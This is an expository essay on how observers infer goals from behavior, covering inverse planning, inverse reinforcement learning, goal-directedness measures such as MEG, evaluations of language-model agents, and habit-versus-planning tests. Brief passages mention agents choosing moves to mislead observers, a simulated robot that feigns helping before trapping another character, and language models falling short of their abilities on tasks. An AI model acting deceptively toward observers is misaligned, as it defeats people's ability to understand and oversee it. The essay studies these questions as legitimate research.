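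If an observer can add subgoals freely, any path can be explained perfectly by supposing that the agent wanted to visit every square on it. Bayes' rule counteracts this if complicated goals start with a lower probability, because adding a subgoal then improves the explanation only if it makes the observed moves much more likely.

In the third experiment by Baker and colleagues, participants inferred a subgoal when the agent made a detour through the same square from several starting points, and they were more confident when the detour was longer. They did not infer one when a wall explained the bend in the path, or when the paths had no square in common along the way.

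In chess, a detour is a move that lowers the program's chance of winning. Suppose a program has two sensible moves, one of which trades queens. Under the first hypothesis, a move's value to the program is its chance of winning after that move, in percentage points. Under the second, trading queens adds 10 points to that value. Let β be 0.2 per point.

| Effect of the trade on the chance of winning | Chance of trading if it only wants to win | Chance of trading if it also likes trades | Odds for the second hypothesis multiply by |
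|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 5 points | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| Raises it by 5 points | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Raises it by 50 points | 0.99995 | 0.999994 | 1.00004 |

Suppose the second hypothesis starts with a probability of 10 percent. Three trades that each lose 5 points raise it to 69 percent. Three trades that each gain 50 points leave it almost unchanged, because wanting to win already explains them. So we have reason to say that a program likes trading queens, in addition to wanting to win, mainly when the trades lose points. Dennett's program that brought its queen out too early had a preference of this kind.

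Often, though, the spectator means that the program traded queens as a way to win. The trade is then part of the plan that follows from the final goal, and it would be a mistake to attribute a separate preference for trades to the program. Edited positions, like those for the knight sacrifice, can show whether the program chose the move because it traded queens.

The opponent also makes a player's goal harder to infer. A move that looks like a mistake may be a trap, so its value depends on what the program expects the other side to notice. A player may also choose moves to mislead anyone trying to infer its aims. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes software that plans animations by their effect on a simulated observer. In one, a robot seems to be helping another character to its destination by pushing it along, but then keeps pushing and traps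 it against a wall. Halfway through, an observer who assumes that the robot is pursuing its goal as efficiently as possible will be wrongly confident that it is helping.

### Many rewards fit the same moves

A short list of goals may leave out the right one. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the agent's whole reward function, the rule that gives the reward for each state or action. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there are always many. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal.

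The softmax rule rules out this example, since an agent with no reward at stake would choose at random, but other cases remain. Suppose a chess program gets 1 point for winning. A second program also gets 9 points whenever it captures a queen, but loses those points when the game ends. The two programs' totals are the same for every game. After a capture, the second program's expected future reward is 9 points lower whatever it plays next, so its moves differ in value by the same amounts as the first program's. The softmax rule therefore predicts identical play from both. Doubling all rewards and halving β also leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends earlier results on this kind of ambiguity to more ways of planning and to tasks with random outcomes.

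Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The queen bonus that the program must give back never affects what it does, so we lose nothing by leaving it out of the description. The ambiguity between cheese and corner is harmful because the two goals lead to the same behavior in the training mazes but different behavior elsewhere.

Experiments can remove much of the harmful ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016) considered an observer who can choose the environments in which an optimal agent acts. If the observer is free to change how actions lead from one state to another, a fairly small number of experiments recovers the reward function as fully as observing behavior can. In the maze, for example, the experimenter could put the cheese 2 steps away by the left path and 12 by the right, and the corner 12 steps away by the left and 2 by the right. One turn would then multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000,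 instead of 7.4.

This is a strong reply to Ng and Russell, but it assumes that the agent is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption and prove that behavior can't reveal both an agent's reward and its irrationality, because any policy fits many combinations of the two. Suppose an agent in the maze wants to be as far from the cheese as possible, so that the value of an action equals the remaining distance, but its β is −1, so that it favors actions it values less. At the fork, its chance of turning left is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88, the same as for a sensible agent that wants the cheese. The two agents also match in every other maze, so no set of experiments can tell them apart.

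Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity isn't enough to rule out such an odd combination. A perfectly rational agent that is rewarded for making exactly the moves it makes also fits any behavior, and this explanation can be short. If "plays the best move for winning" describes a program's moves, then "gets a reward for playing the best move for winning" is only slightly longer. The observer must assume something about how the agent's choices relate to its goals, because the moves alone can't show this.

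For game-playing programs, it is reasonable to assume β is positive. Training is unlikely to produce a program that consistently chooses the worst move by its own standards, and Dennett's requirement that most of an agent's beliefs be true also counts against it. Milder errors are the practical problem. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that most methods assume one of three simple models, all of which in effect treat the agent as optimal apart from some noise. Real behavior usually departs from these models. For example, if the cheese is on the left, an agent that wants the corner but habitually turns left will look as if it wants the cheese. The experimenter can test for this by mirroring the maze, which moves the cheese to the right without changing the agent's habit.

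### Motives and values in a navigation game

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2026) measured how much an observer can infer about an agent from its behavior when the experimenters know the right answer. A language model, Llama 3.1-8B, played characters crossing a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", the moral alignments from Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. These alignments are closer to values than to beliefs about facts, so the study doesn't show how well an observer could infer what a chess program expects its opponent to play.

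Instead of using inverse planning, Starace and Soule trained neural networks on labeled examples, using 10,338 games with about 1.2 million steps in total. The networks identified the motive 98 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best network identified the belief system only 34 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. In bits of information, which account for the different numbers of categories, the networks recovered 1.95 of 2 bits about the motive and 0.52 of 3.17 bits about the belief system.

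Starace and Soule explain the difference by how closely each property is tied to particular actions. A character that wants wealth keeps picking up valuable things, but one that helps a stranger may be acting from kindness, following a rule or hoping for a favor. Harmful acts have fewer innocent explanations. The networks recognized chaotic evil characters 59 percent of the time but lawful neutral ones only 23 percent.

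The gap is so large that some of it is probably real, but the design made motives easy to find. The dungeon contained items chosen to appeal to particular motives, and the researchers kept only games in which the character behaved consistently with its profile. Besides the moves, the networks received text, including questions the characters asked, such as what a scepter was worth.

The values, meanwhile, may have been harder to identify because the characters didn't always act on them. In one of the study's examples, a chaotic evil character reports a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, and the scoring system rates this action 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the character's profile. The label records the values the researchers assigned to the language model, which may differ from the values that guided its choices.

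High accuracy also depended on which model was playing. When Starace and Soule tested the same networks on games played by three other language models, accuracy fell to 59 to 64 percent on motives and 11 to 22 percent on belief systems. For one of the models, the belief-system network put 99 percent of the games in a single category. The networks had learned how one model's motives show in its behavior. Retraining them on each new model might help, but Starace and Soule did not test this.

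## How much evidence do the moves give that there is a goal at all?

Inverse planning compares goals only with one another, so one goal will rank highest even if the agent pursues none. Considering more goals doesn't help, because for any behavior there is some utility function that fits it. To find out whether a goal explains the moves, an observer has to compare that goal with an explanation that involves no goal, such as a simple program or random choice.

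### Goal-seekers and simple programs

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with simple programs. What they call a device is a rule that turns what a system has observed and done so far into its next action. What they call an agent is a system that pursues a goal as well as possible, apart from occasional errors (a goal-seeker, for short). If the observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

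P(goal-seeker | moves) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and D is their probability averaged over all the devices.

These averages depend on each hypothesis's initial weight. An ideal observer might consider every possible program and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. But some of those programs consist of a general procedure for pursuing goals plus a particular goal. A device could then imitate any goal-seeker with a fixed number of extra bits for that procedure, so a goal would never be a much better explanation than a device.

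Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run. But nearly everything might now look like a goal-seeker, because the penalty doesn't count the time the goal hypotheses need to compute the best action. To compensate, they propose giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight such as 2^−2ℓ. This correction is rather arbitrary in size, and it also penalizes real goals that take many bits to state.

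Their experiments avoid these difficulties by limiting the devices and goals under consideration. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons, along a path the experimenters choose. The devices respond only to the triangle's last action and the kind of cell in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible actions in each, or about 280 trillion deterministic devices. The only goals are the four balloons.

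| What the triangle did | Better explanation | How many times as likely it made the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | Device | Over 30 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Goal-seeker | Over 900 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Goal-seeker | Nearly 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

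The inefficient path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. It is longer, and an agent that simply reacted to the next cell would rarely get to a balloon so hard to reach.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. Assuming that a goal-seeker keeps one goal throughout, a device explained the moves better by a factor of about a trillion. But when Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, a goal-seeker became the better explanation by a factor of hundreds of trillions. So a poor score for the goal-seeker may only mean that the observer is wrong about how the agent pursues its goals.

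Two of the other results are weaker than they look. People might say that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, but the experiment didn't test this goal because it wasn't on the list. The comparison gave a 92 percent probability that the random triangle was a device, but neither explanation fits it. Its 100 moves are about 20 times as likely under a hypothesis that chooses each of the four actions with equal probability as they are under the device hypotheses. Comparing only two families of hypotheses, like comparing only two goals, can give one of them a high probability even when neither fits.

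Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, because whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's background knowledge and starting weights. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether anyone can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents by asking if their behavior is optimal for some task.

The verdict also doesn't show whether the system plans. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. It only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

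### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random choice instead. They build on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict it, and they measure how much it helps. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies to a policy π and a utility function U:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n_t) ) ]

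Here a_t is the action the agent takes in state s_t, and n_t is the number of actions available there. π_β is the policy of an imaginary agent that pursues U and chooses actions by the softmax rule with rationality parameter β. The first logarithm measures how well this policy predicts the real agent's action, and the second measures how well random guessing does. We add up the differences over each game, average the totals over the games the real agent plays, and use the β that gives the highest average.

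The softmax rule comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random policy that fits our assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues assume only that the agent achieves a certain average utility. For each level it could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In games where the next state depends only on the current state and action, this policy always has the softmax form, and β sets the average utility, with an infinite β giving perfect play.

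In a game with several steps, the value of an action also depends on how the agent will play later:

Q_t(s, a) = E [ U_t + (1/β) · ln Σ_a′ exp(β · Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ]

U_t is the utility gained at this step, s′ is the next state, and the sum is over the actions a′ available there. At the last step only U_t remains. When β is large, the logarithmic term is close to the value of the best next action, so the formula approaches the usual calculation of best play. When β is smaller, the formula also accounts for noise in the agent's later choices.

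### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or right with equal probability. It goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The imaginary mouse then goes toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The score is

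0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

No other β gives a higher score:

| β | Predicted chance of going toward the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.69 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 98% | −0.13 |

With β = 2, the prediction is worse than guessing, because it gives a very low probability to the mouse's frequent wrong turns. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the best β is infinite and the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Dividing by 0.69 converts the scores to bits. The supposed goal shortens the record of each choice by 1 bit for the perfect mouse and by 0.28 bits for the mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time.

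The observer has to fit β because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If β were always 1, the observer could predict the perfect mouse better just by making the cheese worth 2 and its absence −2.

In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues find β step by step:

1. Start with some β, such as 0.
2. Calculate the values Q, working backward from the last step, and from them the policy π_β.
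3. Subtract the imaginary agent's average utility from the real agent's. The real mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and at β = 0 the imaginary one averages 0, so the difference is 0.6.
4. Add the difference, multiplied by a step size, to β. With a step size of 1, β becomes 0.6.
5. Repeat from step 2 until β stops changing, then calculate the score.

For the mouse, β starts at 0, rises to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, and settles at 0.69, where both mice average 0.6. The score has a single peak, so the procedure can't get stuck at the wrong β. If the real agent plays perfectly, β keeps growing, but the score still approaches its correct value.

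If the observer doesn't know what the agent might be pursuing, MEG is the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class. MacDermott and colleagues represent this class with a small neural network that assigns a utility to each state, and they search for the highest score by adjusting the network's weights along with β. This search can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

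### Random errors and easy goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. In 30 percent of steps, wind pushes it an extra square upward. It gets 10 points on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, the agents followed the best policy but acted at random with a fixed probability.

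| Probability of a random action | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall toward zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should, but the score for the true reward falls surprisingly fast. A perfect agent scored 37.8 in the second experiment, so acting at random only a tenth of the time seems to remove over 90 percent of the score. This is probably because random actions near the cliff lose a lot of reward, and the softmax rule treats such errors as rare unless β is low. But a low β predicts the agent's other moves badly. A low score can therefore mean that the agent's errors differ from the kind the model assumes, rather than that the agent hardly pursues the goal.

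In the second experiment, all the agents were perfect, but MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by adding more goal squares.

| Goal squares in each direction from the corner | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward roughly halves, although it rises slightly at the end. In the first row, it is higher than the score for the best utility function the search found, so the search can miss the best utility function.

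An easy goal gets a low score because many policies achieve it, so achieving it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to. If only one of White's 21 legal moves wins and a program always plays it, the program scores ln 21, or 3.04. If 20 of the 21 moves win equally well and the program always plays one of those 20, it scores only ln(21/20), or 0.05, because winning from such a position is almost no evidence that it was trying to win.

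The right-hand column stays high because the perfect agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path more precisely than one that rewards them all. Similarly, if the chess program always chose the same one of the 20 winning moves, a utility function that favored the resulting position would give it the full 3.04. That score wouldn't show that the position was the program's goal. The CliffWorld agent's reward covered all the goal squares, and it would presumably have gone to others if the nearest ones had been blocked. A high score for an inferred utility function shows that the behavior is far from random, but the function may still be wrong.

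### Why avoiding the cheese scores as high as finding it

A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. In general, a policy that minimizes a utility function scores as high as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the agent got its results by accident. A mouse can't reliably avoid the cheese without responding to where the cheese is.

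Losing at chess is hard if the opponent is also trying to lose, so a program that loses nearly every such game must be good at predicting what its moves lead to. But almost any policy loses to a strong opponent, so those losses are weak evidence that a program is trying to lose.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random play, but they leave the sign out for simplicity. An observer who uses their version should check the sign of β before naming the goal, because it would be misleading to call cheese the goal of a mouse that avoids it.

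### Lack of ability or lack of aim

The mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time might have a poor sense of smell and always go where it thinks the cheese is. Or it might know exactly where the cheese is and sometimes not bother to go to it. MEG is 0.19 in both cases because the behavior is the same.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring the agent's abilities independently. They define goal-directedness as

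GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the agent's abilities allow − random result)

The mouse finds the cheese 80 percent of the time, and random choice would find it half the time. If a separate test shows that the mouse can smell which side the cheese is on only 80 percent of the time, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its sense of smell is perfect, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Unlike MEG, this measure is negative for a mouse that does worse than random.

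Everitt and colleagues used it on eight language models in the spring of 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could take as many noisy measurements of each block as it liked. They tested separately how well the model could estimate the height of one block, and simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and most fell short of what their abilities allowed. One model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each only once.

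This correction is useful, but it depends on the agent doing its best in the separate test. A mouse that doesn't care about cheese may not bother to smell properly in that test either, and would then look unable rather than unwilling. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less motivation than large ones. They also test only for the goal in the instructions, so they could miss another goal, such as finishing quickly, in a model that stops measuring early.

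### What the observer chooses to measure

MEG depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the agent might "want" to make the moves it makes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using only the states that result. In chess this is not enough, because the position after a move usually shows which move was played. A program that always moves its leftmost movable piece would score very highly for a utility function that favored the positions those moves produced. The observer has to restrict the utility function further, for instance to the result of the game or the number of pieces left, or give complicated functions less weight, as Orseau and colleagues do.

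An observer who leaves out the relevant outcome can miss a goal that is there. Suppose a program tries to get its queen to a corner, regardless of who wins. If the observer measures only wins and losses, the program will look nearly aimless. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the amount of evidence for a goal that certain variables provide. A low score means that those variables provide little evidence, but the program may still have a goal that involves other variables.

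A means can also look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect one outcome only through another, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward the nearer outcome as toward the more distant one. For example, a chess program can affect the result only through the positions it reaches. If it is strongly goal-directed toward winning, some utility function over positions must explain its moves at least as well as the goal of winning does. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal before the game ends, but MEG can't show whether that goal is an end or only a means.

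The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters, so two nearly identical programs can get very different scores. Suppose two programs differ only in their first move. One then reaches positions where only a single move wins, and the other reaches positions where every move draws. The first will score much higher, although both would play the same way in any later position. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring MEG in altered environments, since an agent's true goal should still predict its behavior there.

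### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do somewhere new, because that also depends on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much the observer can conclude under four assumptions:

1. The agent behaves as if it had a model of what causes what in its world.
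2. This model is right about the effects of each decision in the training environment, a condition they call grounding.
3. The agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.
4. The observer can see this utility and the effects of every decision in the training environment.

An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions in the new environment, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

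In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI can't tell them apart. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure level | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Now every patient also takes a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1. The training data includes outcomes at this level only for types 1 and 4. Treatment A cures both of them and B cures one. The AI could believe anything about the other three types at level 1, so it may expect A to cure anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of patients and B anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the training data perfectly. In the first, A cures 80 percent and B cures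 20, while in the second, A cures 40 percent and B cures 80. The AI would choose A if it had learned the first model and B if it had learned the second, and nothing it did in training would show which.

Their main theorem says exactly when the observer can rule out a decision. If the outcome is yes or no and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out B if and only if

P(level 1 and recovery, given A) + P(level 1 and no recovery, given B) > 1

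In the example, the sum for ruling out B is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the sum for ruling out A is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. If four of the five types had started at level 1, and A had cured all four and B none, the sum for B would have been 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and the observer could have ruled out B. So if fewer than half the training cases had the condition that the new environment imposes on everyone, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

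Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, but weaker assumptions widen them. If the observer knows that something will affect blood pressure but not how, no amount of training data can rule out a decision. The same is true if the agent has learned a different goal from the one the observer sees and the observer doesn't know how the two are related. The maze agent that preferred the corner to the cheese is an example.

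Despite these limits on certainty, an observer may still have good reason to think one model more plausible than another. The rules of chess also determine what each move does to the board, so an observer has less room to attribute strange beliefs to a program that has learned them than to a medical AI. But a trained network may not have learned what follows from a move in positions unlike those it trained on.

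### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments concern cases where every choice is equally good, so MEG gives a score of 0. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese does as well by wandering at random as by searching perfectly. A stone can't move at all, and a mouse that "collects" a black hole will be swallowed whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in these cases, so we can't conclude that the mouse has no goal. They are right, but this isn't a problem for a measure of evidence, since these cases provide no evidence either way. They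 also suggest that the black hole case depends on how we model it, because different moves may lead to different states with the same utility. But if every state has the same utility, random choice is the only maximum entropy policy, and the score is still 0.

The argument that behavior can't reveal a goal in full detail is hard to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or anything yellow, and it may want to eat it now or keep it. A chess program may want to win, to win quickly or to win by a large margin. An experiment can separate any two of these goals by placing the agent in a situation where they lead to different behavior. But there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tested, so "it wants to win" can only mean that this goal predicts the agent's behavior better than the alternatives we have tried.

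Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG models a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff. Each must then reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for chess, which always has an opponent. An experimenter can avoid the problem by having the program play a fixed opponent and treating that opponent's replies as part of the environment, but the score will then depend on which opponent is chosen.

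Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about game-playing agents, because the networks only sorted artificial data points into classes and the test used raw weights instead of the activations that researchers usually study.

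*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the general worry by pointing out that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to particular candidate goals. A relative score need not be arbitrary, because observers who agree on a utility function and a set of situations will calculate the same MEG for the same policy. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

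Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, respond to Rajcic and Søgaard and to Bellot and colleagues by adding internal evidence. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. Its behavior was not entirely consistent with that goal. When they put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its inefficient moves went toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

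In grids without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to read a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, then checked each bad move against this map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were bad on the real grid were among the best moves on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

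That figure probably overstates how many bad moves the model's beliefs explain. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make many bad moves look reasonable by chance. The share was 88.4 percent in grids with few walls but only 37.4 percent in full mazes, where there is usually one right direction. When the researchers altered the activations to move the agent or the goal on the map, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The model may therefore not have used the map that the probe read from a single layer to choose its moves.

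## What behavior separates planning from trained habit?

A high score for goal-directedness doesn't show whether an agent works out where each move leads or repeats what was rewarded in training. Psychologists devised tests for this distinction in laboratory animals long before anyone trained a network to play games.

### Spoiling the food

A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or just because pressing has been rewarded before. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the animal has the goal in memory when it performs a goal-directed action, but not when it acts from habit. Both produce the same behavior as long as the food keeps coming.

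Outcome devaluation separates them. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the usual design:

1. The animal learns to press one lever for one flavor of pellet and another lever for a second flavor.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter spoils one flavor, for instance by pairing it with illness.
3. The animal gets the levers back, but no pellets come out.

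An animal that anticipates the pellets will now avoid the lever for the spoiled flavor. One that acts from habit will press both levers as before, because pressing either lever has not yet had a bad result. The experimenter withholds the pellets so that the animal can't learn a lever's new value by using it. The second lever serves as a check on appetite, since an animal that has simply lost its appetite would press both levers less.

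*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of access to the flavor they had been working for than after the same time with a different flavor.

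The Q-learning program that learned to sacrifice its knight on g6 would fail this test. If checkmate were changed to count as a loss, the program would still sacrifice the knight, because its stored estimates would not change until it played the moves again. A program that searched under the new rule would stop making the sacrifice immediately. Since Ashton and Franklin count habitual actions as intentional, the test is more relevant to planning than to intention.

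An animal that keeps pressing after the outcome is devalued is harder to interpret than one that stops. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the procedure doesn't really lower the outcome's value, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Lack of practice can also look like habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored the devaluation after 2 or 8 training sessions, adjusted to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. Habit formed through repetition could explain why they ignored it after 31 sessions, but hardly why they did so after 2 or 8.

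Testing a trained policy network is also difficult because it usually receives a position but no information about what winning is worth. The experimenter therefore can't lower the value of checkmate and can only edit the position so that the line no longer leads to mate. If the network then abandons the line, a richer learned pattern could explain the change without planning.

### Two steps and a rare turn

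The two-step task tests for planning without spoiling a reward. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave it to 17 people for 201 trials each. On every trial, a person chose between two options, A and B. A led to state X 70 percent of the time and to state Y otherwise, while B did the reverse. In either state, the person chose again between two options, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

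The informative trials are those where someone chooses option A, reaches state b by the rare route, and receives a reward. A habit learner credits A and repeats it, while a planner credits b and switches to option B, the best way to return there.

To see this in numbers, suppose that each state has a single chance of paying, that the person estimates both chances at 0.5, and that a payment moves an estimate halfway to 1. The planner raises its estimate for b to 0.75 and calculates:

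A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The habit learner instead raises its estimate for A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5. The two tend to respond to the four kinds of trial as follows:

| Previous trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, paid | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common route, not paid | Switches | Switches |
| Rare route, paid | Repeats | Switches |
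| Rare route, not paid | Switches | Repeats |

People used both planning and habit. Payment made them more likely to repeat their choice, but this effect depended on the route. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 39 percent on planning and 61 percent on habit. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, an area researchers had linked to habit learning, reflected both strategies. It reflected planning more in people whose choices showed more planning.

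### Habits that look like plans

The original task gives people little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner was rewarded on 55.7 percent of trials and a habit learner on 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for random choice. Animals tend to give up on a demanding strategy that brings so little extra reward, so researchers using the task with animals have to make planning more rewarding. In Akam and colleagues' version, the common route occurs 80 percent of the time. One state gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9 percent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 percent.

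This version also rewards a more sophisticated habit:

- After a payment in a, choose A.
- After a payment in b, choose B.
- After no payment in a, choose B.
- After no payment in b, choose A.

An agent that follows these rules never considers where A or B leads, yet its choices match every entry in the planner's column. An observer can still tell it apart from a planner by looking at earlier trials, because the agent's choice depends only on the previous trial, while a planner builds up its estimates over many.

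Akam and colleagues then simulated an agent that this check doesn't expose. It continually estimates which state currently gives more reward and has a fixed choice for each case. It collected about as much reward as the planner and behaved almost identically. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models of both to the choices, but they used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas people typically do about 200 trials.

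They don't think this undermines most of the results with people, who know how the task works and get little practice at it. They are more worried about the results with animals that were trained for a long time. Game-playing networks are like these animals in this respect, since they often train on millions of positions.

One remedy is to change which state each option usually leads to. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* did this by occasionally swapping the common and rare routes, so that a reward in b no longer always favored B. Akam and colleagues also suggest using neural data when behavior can't distinguish planning from habit. This approach is much easier with an artificial network, since the experimenter can record and change every activation.

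### How many moves ahead?

Other researchers assume that a player plans and try to measure how far ahead. In many positions, including the knight position, different search depths favor different moves. Researchers can collect such positions and test which depth best predicts a player's choices.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, argue that chess is too complex for good estimates of planning depth, while common laboratory tasks are too simple for anyone to plan far. They used four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Their model builds a tree of possible continuations. In each round, it picks a promising position, scores the moves available there with a formula, and passes the results back up the tree. It repeats this until it stops at random. Fitting the model to a player's moves gives an estimate of how long that player searches.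 *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), which adapts the model, reports an average of 636 rounds for experienced players, or a depth of about five.

Van Opheusden and colleagues found that players searched deeper as they improved. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, see this as contributing to the long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognizing patterns.

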